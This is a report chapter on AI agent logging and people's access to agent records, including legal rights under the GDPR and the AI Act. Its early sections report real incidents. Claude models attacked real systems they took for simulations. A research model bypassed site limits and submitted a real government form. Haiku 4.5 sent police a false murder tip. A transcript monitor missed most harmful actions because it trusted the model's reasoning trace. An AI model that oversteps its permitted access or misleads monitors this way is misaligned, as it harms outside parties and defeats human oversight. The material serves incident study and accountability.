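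Tools that read the model's internal activity gave weaker support. At 234 actions, the trace included an explicit statement that the environment was simulated. At 44 of these (19%), the tools found an internal signal that it was real. Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive on their own.

Part of the explanation may be a kind of momentum. Researchers inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 that it must not touch any system outside its task. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents. An insurer might therefore have its software repeat the approval rule just before an agent refuses a claim, instead of stating it once at the start of the agent's instructions. Better still, the software could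 enforce the rule itself.

### Other models, other causes

The reanalysis also weakened the most reassuring finding in the July report. The research model had recognised a real company and stopped attacking it, apparently by its own judgement. When researchers reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic could not establish how much luck was involved, because ten-action reruns cannot show whether the model's chance of stopping stays the same over a longer run. Suppose the model has an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions. Over 200 further actions it would stop with probability $1 - 0.945^{20}$, or about 68%, so it would probably give up in the end. But if a model that carries on once is likely to carry on again, it might continue indefinitely.

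The research model also behaved much better when researchers changed its instructions to let it end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. It then always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target had gone offline. This supports the July view that the design of the test contributed to the attack, although a model that harms strangers because it has no approved way to quit still has a serious flaw.

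Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It answered yes 89% of the time when researchers asked whether the company it was attacking was real, and 75% of the time when they asked whether it was authorised to access the system. When they asked who had granted the authorisation, it answered every time that it had none.

The resampling experiments are consistent with those answers. In unmodified reruns, Opus 4.7 took some action against the real site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the site saying access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, mostly limited to reading pages, and a more forceful note from the operator cut it to zero. Telling Opus 4.7 that the target was off limits would therefore probably have prevented the attack, but telling it that the target was real would not have. An investigator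 who assumed that all the incidents had the same cause would have missed this.

Anthropic has examined the early version of Opus 4.6 less closely. That model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, which is largely why Anthropic is less worried about this incident than the others.

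### A monitor that made the same mistake

Anthropic also asked whether its existing monitors would have caught the incidents. One of them checks transcripts after the fact, including the reasoning trace, mainly for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the trace led it to treat the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless. When researchers removed the trace and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

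The monitor had made much the same mistake as Anthropic's staff in July. Both could see the model's actions but gave too much weight to its account of them. Removing the trace would not always help, since Anthropic thinks the same monitor caught the research model only because that model noticed the harm and wrote about it. It would be safer to run the reviewer both with and without the trace, and have a person check any transcript where the results differ.

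### What the reanalysis leaves open

Anthropic used language models to classify most of the answers and traces in its experiments. It designed these graders and read outputs they had flagged, but it could not check everything, and it acknowledges that some graders may be badly designed or calibrated. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than individual rates. The rise from 11% to 88% is more dependable than either number because a grader that is too strict or too lenient would usually affect both.

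Since reruns can carry over bad behaviour from earlier in a transcript, Anthropic also built new simulated exercises and ran models through them from the start. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But in every harmful run the model treated the situation as fake in some way, this time correctly. Nobody knows how closely these rates would match those on real systems.

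Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's account of its reasoning. The experiments can still support the narrower conclusion that Mythos 5's written statements about the simulation poorly predicted what it would do.

Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Milder forms appeared in training but did not become more common as it went on, so the training did not obviously reward them. The choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release does look important. Anthropic had trained two, one with exercises meant to teach appropriate boundaries, for example by rewarding the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the version without the exercises, which employees had found much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy.

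Anthropic later resumed training from a saved midway copy of the model, using a broader set of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. Investigators needed the record of a decision people had made before the run, and a saved model on which to test its effect, because they could not have learned any of this from the transcripts of the incidents.

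The reanalysis contained ordinary errors too. On 10 September Anthropic corrected two figures. The malicious package had stayed online for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had entered one neighbouring system, not several. Both corrected figures match the July report, so comparing the two documents before publication would have caught the errors.

The withdrawn conclusion has also kept circulating. The Next Web covered the September report in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, but still wrote that the environment had accidentally lied to the model "and the model believed it", which is close to the claim Anthropic had just withdrawn. An insurer that sends a regulator a confident early explanation may have just as much trouble correcting it later.

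### A false tip to the police

A month later, on 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts them into four kinds. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it considered them significantly less severe than the earlier intrusions.

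Most were forms of what the company calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. 凤凰网's *Anthropic测试中的AI智能体擅自访问政府网站、提交虚假表单，公司已向白宫汇报* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on The New York Times, describes one example. An unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by mistake, so the model went to the website that hosts the real form and submitted it there.

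The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), its task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model left the name and contact fields empty.

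The model's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and making any "destructive" submission, according to an AFP report quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). Whether a false tip counts as "destructive" is debatable, so an auditor who checked the run against this list might not have recorded a clear violation. A plain ban on submitting forms to real websites would have been easier to follow and audit.

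The police first learned of the tip when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never gone to investigators. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic itself discovered the tip only after more than two months. If so, the company notified the police within about three weeks of finding it, and most of the delay was in detection.

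| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 intrusion | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| Intrusions in the July report | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation still unreached on 30 July |
| False police tip | 18 July | Reportedly more than two months later | 7 October |

The July search began five days after the model sent the tip, but it covered cybersecurity evaluations, and the model had been doing a form-filling exercise on ordinary websites. The September announcement was only that the wider scan had found nothing else of similar severity, so people were wrong to read it as ruling out milder cases like this one.

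Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by switching off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic also said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. The harm was small because a spam filter happened to work. If the tip had reached a detective, it might have wasted police time or directed suspicion at somebody innocent. The form had no name or contact details, so the police would have had little chance of tracing the tip to an AI model without Anthropic's logs.

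## What developers, users and affected people should each see

The Philadelphia police learned that an AI model had written the false murder tip they received only because Anthropic told them. The travel claimant similarly depends on the insurer for information. Chan, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that a deployer can generally see all of an agent's outputs, while a company that supplies a tool sees only the part involving its own service. The database company therefore knows that the agent looked up the claimant's medical history, but not that her claim was then refused. The claimant neither deploys the agent nor supplies a tool, so unless she has a legal right to the record, she sees only what one of the companies chooses to send her.

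### The case for keeping the log with the companies

A system's developers are usually the best at interpreting its logs. They can rerun the model and know how little a reasoning trace may reveal, whereas a claimant might take the trace at face value. But developers can make that mistake too, as Anthropic's own staff did in July 2026. In the travel claim, the claimant can understand the most important entry, the outdated record of her back injury, without help. She would need an expert only to find out why the agent gave the record more weight than her doctor's letter.

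Privacy is a strong reason not to give her the insurer's whole log, which is full of other people's medical letters. But nearly all the personal data in the eleven steps of her own run is hers, so privacy is a weak reason to withhold them. The insurer can check those steps in a few minutes for a handler's name or a stray record from another customer. Other customers' claims would be needed only if someone suspected discrimination, and somebody else can compare those on her behalf.

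Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI*, expect them to resist unfettered access because it would expose those secrets, weaken their competitive advantage and invite scrutiny of their practices. The wish to avoid scrutiny deserves no protection, but the other concerns can be genuine. Reasoning traces are useful for distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. One trace about a cancelled holiday is of almost no use to a competitor, but if the developer had to send a trace to every refused customer, somebody could collect thousands. That risk is a good reason not to disclose traces routinely, but a poor reason to withhold a single trace from an expert who has promised to keep it confidential.

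A transcript can also help attackers and cheats. It may show which tools the agent can use and how it reacts to instructions hidden in a document. If the insurer tells a customer that claiming £40 less would have avoided a fraud investigation, fraudsters can use that information to stay below the threshold. But telling the travel claimant about the record of her back injury doesn't help her cheat, because only the database company can change it. The insurer has a much stronger reason to keep secret the rules it applies to everyone than the facts it used about her.

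### The case for showing the people concerned

The claimant has lost the price of a holiday, so she has the best reason to look for a mistake, but she has almost no evidence. The insurer, which has the best evidence, saves money if she accepts a wrong refusal, so it has little financial reason to look for this kind of mistake.

She also knows things that the log lacks. The doctor's letter and the database record conflicted about her back, and without the overnight correction, nothing in the companies' files would have shown which was right. She could have settled it with a discharge letter from her physiotherapist, but only if she knew that her back was the issue, and the refusal email did not mention it.

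*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving a person information that she "can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". The insurer's email does not meet this definition, because the claimant can deny having a condition but cannot identify the faulty record. A sentence naming the record and its source would probably be enough. Many people have not been given this kind of information. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites the Houston teachers who lost their contracts after algorithmic decisions, and says people in their position have little information about how the decision was made or how to challenge it.

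A company that keeps the whole record also judges its own work. As Cen and colleagues note, without external audits companies test their AI systems only internally. In the travel claim, for example, the insurer broke an approval rule that the claimant doesn't know about, and it would have to reopen her claim if it admitted the breach. She can raise the breach only if someone shows her both the rule and the approval field.

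She is still not a neutral reader, and she may quote one line of a transcript out of context, as the insurer may. The insurer can also use access as an excuse, by sending her eleven steps of technical records and leaving her to find the fault. *Information That Matters* (2024) interviewed people with little knowledge of AI about two systems, one that predicts employment and one that monitors health. They asked about the data and about each system's context, use and specifications, and the researchers concluded that explanations of AI rarely address what affected people want to know. A transcript would answer some of these questions about the travel claim, but it would not show whether a person at the insurer can overrule the agent.

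### What developers show the deployer

Even a generous insurer cannot show the claimant reasoning that it never received. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold the raw reasoning of the models they host:

- **Anthropic.** According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text. Customers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, but recent models return an empty field by default. Some of them may refuse a request to set out their internal reasoning in the answer instead.
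- **OpenAI.** Customers have to switch summaries on, and OpenAI may require them to verify their organisation first.
- **Google.** Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, also leaves summaries off by default. Some come back empty, for instance when the model did little reasoning.

A summary is a weaker record than a trace, because the model that writes it may leave out a sentence that mattered. Anthropic says it uses summaries to prevent misuse, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason. OpenAI also sometimes removes earlier reasoning from a conversation, such as when a customer switches to a less capable model, partly to guard against distillation. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this secrecy protects the public rather than the business.

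All three companies do send the customer the reasoning in encrypted form. The customer's software returns it unchanged with the next request so that the model can continue from it. Anthropic's version is a copy of the full reasoning, and OpenAI includes encrypted reasoning by default for customers with zero data retention. An insurer that stores the encrypted reasoning already has a copy of the trace, though it can't read it. But the companies built this feature for continuing conversations and have not promised to decrypt anything for an investigator, so the insurer should ask for that promise in its contract.

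What the deployer sees can also change without its consent. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return summaries. An insurer that upgraded would no longer have had the full reasoning to log. In 2026, customers who had chosen OpenAI's "concise" summaries found them blank. Someone replying in the forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* reproduced the fault on three models and passed it on to the company.

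An insurer that wants the whole trace can run an open-weight model itself. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how software should pass on the raw reasoning of the company's open models. These models are less capable than OpenAI's best hosted ones, but many travel claims are routine, so some insurers might accept a weaker model to get a complete record.

### The Singapore Consensus

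The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research is the broadest recent statement on who should be able to inspect an agent's record. It came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A companion report on AI agents includes auditability among its ten principles. The report calls on developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected, and to build audit interfaces where end users can inspect what the agent did on their behalf.

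In the travel claim, the agent acted for the insurer, so the end user is the claims handler, and an interface of this kind would not be for the claimant. A separate principle, legibility, covers her, because it holds that users, deployers and affected outsiders should all be able to understand an agent's decisions. The consensus does not specify which fields she should receive. It also notes that more research is needed on the risks agents pose to people who have no part in operating them.

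The consensus is not binding, and the insurer would still depend on the developer even if the developer followed it. A developer can log every reasoning trace, as the consensus recommends, and refuse to let the insurer read any of them.

### Whether people can use the record

Some skilled users consult these records. In a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 67.0% check an agent's reasoning trace or logs and 73.9% manually review its changes. But people who read a log may still miss mistakes in it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb, and a small study in which engineers paid less attention as a task went on.

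Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 people each. In the first, employees of a large technology firm used an agent that controls a web browser and lists its actions as it works. Their tasks were to add a pizza to a shopping cart, collect recipes for tuna appetizers, and calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the first task, five of ten at the second and ten of twelve at the third, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

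The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With 12 participants, the study could have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy. Still, the researchers warn with good reason that the usual list of steps creates "an illusion of accountability", because participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

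Better presentation helps people find facts. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as how it had spent its time and what files it had produced. Their accuracy was 80% with the agent's standard dashboard and 93% with a purpose-built display. A claimant needs to look up such facts too, but she also has to judge whether the decision was right.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested that judgement in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed secondary-school graduates an AI's answers to science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve. Half the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 participants saw one kind of explanation.

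| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this better for the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The trace raised acceptance of right answers only, so it helped somewhat. Showing arguments for and against reduced mistaken trust the most, from 54.2% to 46.9%, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop has a margin of error of about 14 points. Customer satisfaction is a poor test of an explanation, since people rated the one-sided argument the most helpful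 and the trace the least.

Unlike these participants, the travel claimant can check the main fact herself. She also starts out disagreeing with the decision. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model's reasoning depended mostly on whether they agreed with its verdict, and that those who agreed noticed fewer errors. She may therefore spot a flaw that the handler would overlook, but she may also reject a correct refusal.

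### Dividing access to the travel claim

These results suggest that the insurer should start with a short statement of the evidence on both sides and offer the transcript to anyone who wants to check it. For the travel claim, the insurer could state that an AI system refused the claim on 14 June because a medical database listed a back injury as under treatment, that the doctor's letter described the injury as healed, and that nobody at the insurer had reviewed the decision. It could then explain how to send a correction.

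Software can draft this account from the log. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes a method that first turns an agent's record into a structured report of each step, then writes a short account from the report. Human evaluators judged these accounts more faithful and complete than those a language model wrote when asked to explain the record directly. An account based on a false log entry will still be false, as with the missing item in the shopping cart, so the insurer should attach the documents themselves.

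The table below shows one reasonable way to divide access. "Under supervision" means that an independent expert, or a reader bound to confidentiality, examines the material in a system that prevents copying.

| Party | By default | On request | Under supervision | Who logs the access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Decision, ground, evidence used, whether a person approved it | Her own run step by step, with times, versions, documents and the approval rule | Her expert sees the agent's instructions and the reasoning trace | Insurer, with a copy to her |
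| Claims handler | Tool calls, results and approvals for claims in her queue | Medical letters for a claim she is reviewing | Claims outside her queue | Insurer's audit team |
| Insurer's audit team | All runs, with names replaced by codes | Names and letters for a disputed run | Reasoning trace, decrypted by the developer | A separate system that the team cannot alter |
| Developer | Request numbers, model versions, errors | Text and trace of its own calls in a disputed run | The insurer's log of the same run | Developer, with a copy to the insurer |
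| Regulator | Deposited hashes | The complete run and the insurer's rules | Other customers' claims, reruns of the model | Insurer and developer, each for its own records |

The claimant can easily get the facts about her own case, and her expert can examine the material that might help a competitor or a fraudster. The access log matters because any of these readers could leak a medical letter. The claimant should be able to see who has opened her letter, by role if not by name. She shouldn't see when the regulator opened it if that would alert the insurer to an investigation.

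The handler and the claimant have conflicting interests in parts of this record. An interface that lets the handler inspect everything the agent did also lets her read a stranger's medical letter. The claimant may want to know whether a handler who clicked "approve" had opened the file and for how long, but the handler could fairly regard sharing that information as surveillance at work. The table lets the claimant see whether someone approved the refusal, while the handler's name and reading time can go to the regulator.

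The conflict is sharper when the user controls the record. Suppose a landlord pastes five applications for a flat into a general-purpose chatbot and asks it to choose a tenant. He probably considers the conversation private, and he may be able to delete it. A rejected applicant may never learn that it exists. Letting her read it would reveal four other people's finances, but if the landlord alone controls it, nobody can check whether the chatbot rejected her because of her name. The best compromise is probably for the chatbot's developer to preserve that one conversation once she complains, and to release it only to an investigator.

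## Legal rights to obtain the record

If the insurer refuses to add anything to its one-sentence email, the claimant has to rely on the law. She might want three things: an explanation in ordinary words of why the agent refused her claim; her personal data, including the doctor's letter and the medical record that the agent read; and the log itself, which would show all eleven steps, with the times, software versions and missing approval. The law gives people fairly broad rights to explanations and personal data, but they generally get the log itself only through a lawsuit.

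| Law | Who can use it | What they can demand | From whom | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Anyone whose data a company uses | Personal data, and an explanation of fully automated decisions | The company that decides how to use the data | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by certain high-risk AI systems | Explanation | Deployer | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 in practice |
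| Platform Work Directive | People who work through apps such as Uber's | Explanation and written reasons, and evidence in a lawsuit | Platform | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | People harmed by a defective product | Evidence in a lawsuit, including logs | Mainly the manufacturer | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| US discovery | Parties to a lawsuit | Relevant evidence, including logs | The other side, and outsiders by subpoena | Long established |
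| California privacy rules | Consumers facing certain automated decisions | Explanation | The business that made the decision | 1 January 2027 |

In the first case, the claimant and the insurer are both in an EU country. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, but its courts do not have to follow the recent EU rulings.

### Personal data under the GDPR

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the claimant to a copy of her personal data. The first copy is free, and the insurer normally has a month to reply, or three for a complicated request. She doesn't have to give a reason, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for a patient who wanted his dental records for a claim against his dentist. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection. An insurer could try to use such a rule against a claimant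 who was preparing a lawsuit.

Personal data covers the doctor's letter, the database record, the refusal and probably also what the model wrote about the claimant. The Court held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and a sentence in a reasoning trace about the claimant's back injury seems no different. But she has a right to the data, not to the documents that contain it. The Court has said that a company must provide copies of extracts or whole documents when a person needs them to exercise her rights. So the claimant has a good argument for obtaining the log entries that mention her, and a weaker one for obtaining version 14 of the agent's instructions, which are the same for every customer.

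She can also find out when people looked at her file and why. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court held that a customer could demand the dates on which staff had consulted his data and their purposes for doing so, but not the employees' names unless he needed them to exercise his rights.

The claimant should send a second request to the database company, which probably counts as responsible for its own records. She can then see the outdated entry and, if it is still wrong, require the company to correct it. The developer usually handles her data only on the insurer's behalf, so the insurer is responsible for the developer's copy too. It is unsettled how far this responsibility extends to a reasoning trace that the insurer has agreed never to read. The right covers only data that still exists, so it excludes a trace the developer has already deleted.

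### What counts as an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a decision solely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The travel claim probably qualifies, because the agent acted alone and denied her money she says the insurer owes her under a contract. The insurer may also have a problem because the GDPR generally forbids such decisions if they use health data, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest.

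The leading ruling on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit, which did not match the decision.

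An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was inadequate, but Vienna's city council declined to enforce the ruling. She went to another court, which appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

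On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It set a different standard from the expert's. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the right, because most people could not understand them. The company must explain briefly and clearly which of her data it used and how. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

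Under this standard, the insurer could not meet its duty to explain by sending the claimant the eleven-step transcript. It would have to write something like "Our system relied on a medical database that listed your back injury as still under treatment, and gave this more weight than your doctor's letter." The transcript is still relevant because the insurer has to describe what the agent actually did, which the standard reason in the refusal email does not do. The insurer also could not safely pass on a reason that the model gave afterwards.

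A counterfactual is also harder to produce for an agent than for a credit score. Dun & Bradstreet could change a number in its formula and see the new result. The insurer would have to resample the stored transcript with a corrected medical record. Even then, it could report only that the system would probably have paid.

### Who decides what is secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law supported this argument, since it generally denied people access that would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a country cannot settle the question in advance like this. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court. They then weigh the interests on both sides and decide how much the person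 may see.

This is a sensible compromise. If the insurer says that its instructions to the agent are secret, a judge can read version 14 and check whether it instructed the agent to prefer the database to a recent letter. The claimant might then receive just that sentence. But the judge may need an expert to interpret the material, and the claimant still cannot check most of it herself. Somebody also has to bring the dispute to the authority or court, which can be slow. In the Austrian case, which concerned a contract worth €10 a month, more than five years passed between the 2019 ruling in the woman's favour and the Court of Justice's answer.

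### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, most of them from Britain, had already tested the same rights in the Netherlands. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on their three cases on 4 April 2023. The drivers wanted to know how the companies assigned rides, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. Some had lost access to the app after Uber accused them of fraud.

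In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch legal commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) explains that Uber and Ola had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weights at an aggregate level. The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons. The companies objected that this would expose trade secrets, but the court replied that they could protect those secrets without withholding everything.

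In one of the cases, Uber had supplied data as PDF files. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court held that a PDF is not the "structured" and machine-readable form that the GDPR requires when people want to move their data to another company. The claimant could read her single medical record as a PDF, but a drivers' union that wants to audit thousands of rides by comparing them needs a table it can load into software.

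The case about lost accounts depended on whether people had been involved in the decisions. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated each suspected fraud by hand. WageIndicator reports that the court saw no evidence that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber could not give examples of staff speaking to a driver before making a final decision. The court therefore treated deactivations as automated decisions, according to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati.

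An insurer that wants to rely on human review should therefore be able to prove that it happened, for instance with a record of which documents the handler opened before approving a refusal. Insurers have a mixed incentive to keep detailed records, which can help defeat a claim that a decision was automated but can also show that the review was a formality.

The drivers won, but in October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not complied with the order to explain the dismissal of two drivers. WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023) reports that Uber owed €4,000 for each day of delay and that the total had reached €584,000, which is 146 days' worth. A company of Uber's size can easily afford to pay €4,000 a day to keep a method secret.

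Regulators can impose much larger penalties. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The French regulator CNIL's statement *Automated decisions* (2026) traces the case to a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found Uber had deactivated drivers without warning and should have had a person review the decisions first. Uber is appealing and says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026). The fine may persuade other companies to keep better records, but it doesn't give any driver a copy of their own records.

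### Decisions that people make with AI

The Amsterdam court read the GDPR's right to an explanation as covering only fully automated decisions. Metikoš criticised this because an algorithm can have a decisive influence even when a person makes the final choice. He preferred the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 had granted an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

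The Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the ruling, a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A person can then demand an explanation from the company that calculated the score. If an insurer's staff almost always followed an outside company's fraud score, a customer could argue that the outside company owed her an explanation too.

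Article 86 of the AI Act goes further by covering decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a person makes them. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't mention logs. The current text, in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers most systems on the Act's high-risk list but not those that control critical infrastructure. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR comes first for fully automated decisions.

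The starting date for Article 86 is confusing. The Digital Omnibus, in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), delayed the logging duties and most other rules for listed systems to December 2027. It did not delay Article 86, which therefore formally took effect on 2 August 2026 with the rest of the Act. But the amended Act exempts operators of high-risk systems that were already in use before December 2027, unless the design changes significantly after that date. This exemption covers any system in use today, so a bank could reasonably refuse an Article 86 request until December 2027.

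It could perhaps refuse for much longer if it keeps the same system. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to answer an Article 86 request about it. Operators of systems intended for public authorities, however, have to comply by 2 August 2030. The gap is serious because people need this right most for old systems that nobody has looked at recently. People may also not know that they can ask, because the deployer's separate duty to tell them about a high-risk system has been postponed.

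BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of European consumer groups, calls for guidelines on Article 86. Under these, companies would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and a company that refused a request would have to give its reasons by a short deadline. BEUC also argues that the standard from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should apply to Article 86. This is plausible, since both rights exist to help people challenge decisions, but the Court has not ruled on it.

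None of this helps the travel claimant, whose claim falls outside the high-risk list, but she can still use the GDPR.

### Rights for people who work through apps

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. It covers people who work through digital platforms, and much of its chapter on algorithms protects the self-employed as well as employees. A driver or courier will be able to ask for an explanation of a decision that an automated system made or supported, which avoids the dispute the Uber drivers faced over human involvement.

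If a platform suspends or closes a worker's account or refuses to pay him, it has to give him written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. A person, not a computer, has to make any decision to suspend or close the account. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise and reasoned reply. A rejected insurance customer has no comparable right to written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

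The directive also requires that courts hearing a lawsuit under these rules be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence it controls, such as the log. This includes confidential information if the courts can protect it. Workers depend on the national law that implements the directive, because one private party usually cannot sue another directly under a directive. A driver in a country that missed the December deadline may have to wait for that law.

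### Evidence when a product causes harm

The new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to obtain logs after an AI system has physically injured someone. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products. A victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but she must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

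The proof of a defect in an AI system may be in the manufacturer's files. The directive therefore lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has shown that her claim is plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help anyone who has to read a 50,000-token transcript.

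If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise. In the fictional case of Rose, whose care robot wandered about the flat after she fell, this would apply if the manufacturer refused to hand over the black box data. Her family would still have to show that the robot's failure to call for help had made her injuries worse.

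This gives a manufacturer a strong reason not to hide a log but a weaker reason to keep one, because it can disclose only the evidence it has. A victim without a log may be able to use another presumption, which applies when technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove and the product was probably defective. The European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability law with its own rules on disclosing evidence, but withdrew it in 2025.

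The travel claimant cannot use the directive to recover the cost of her holiday. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, but not purely financial losses. It therefore usually will not apply when an AI system wrongly refuses someone credit, a job or an insurance payment.

### Discovery in the United States

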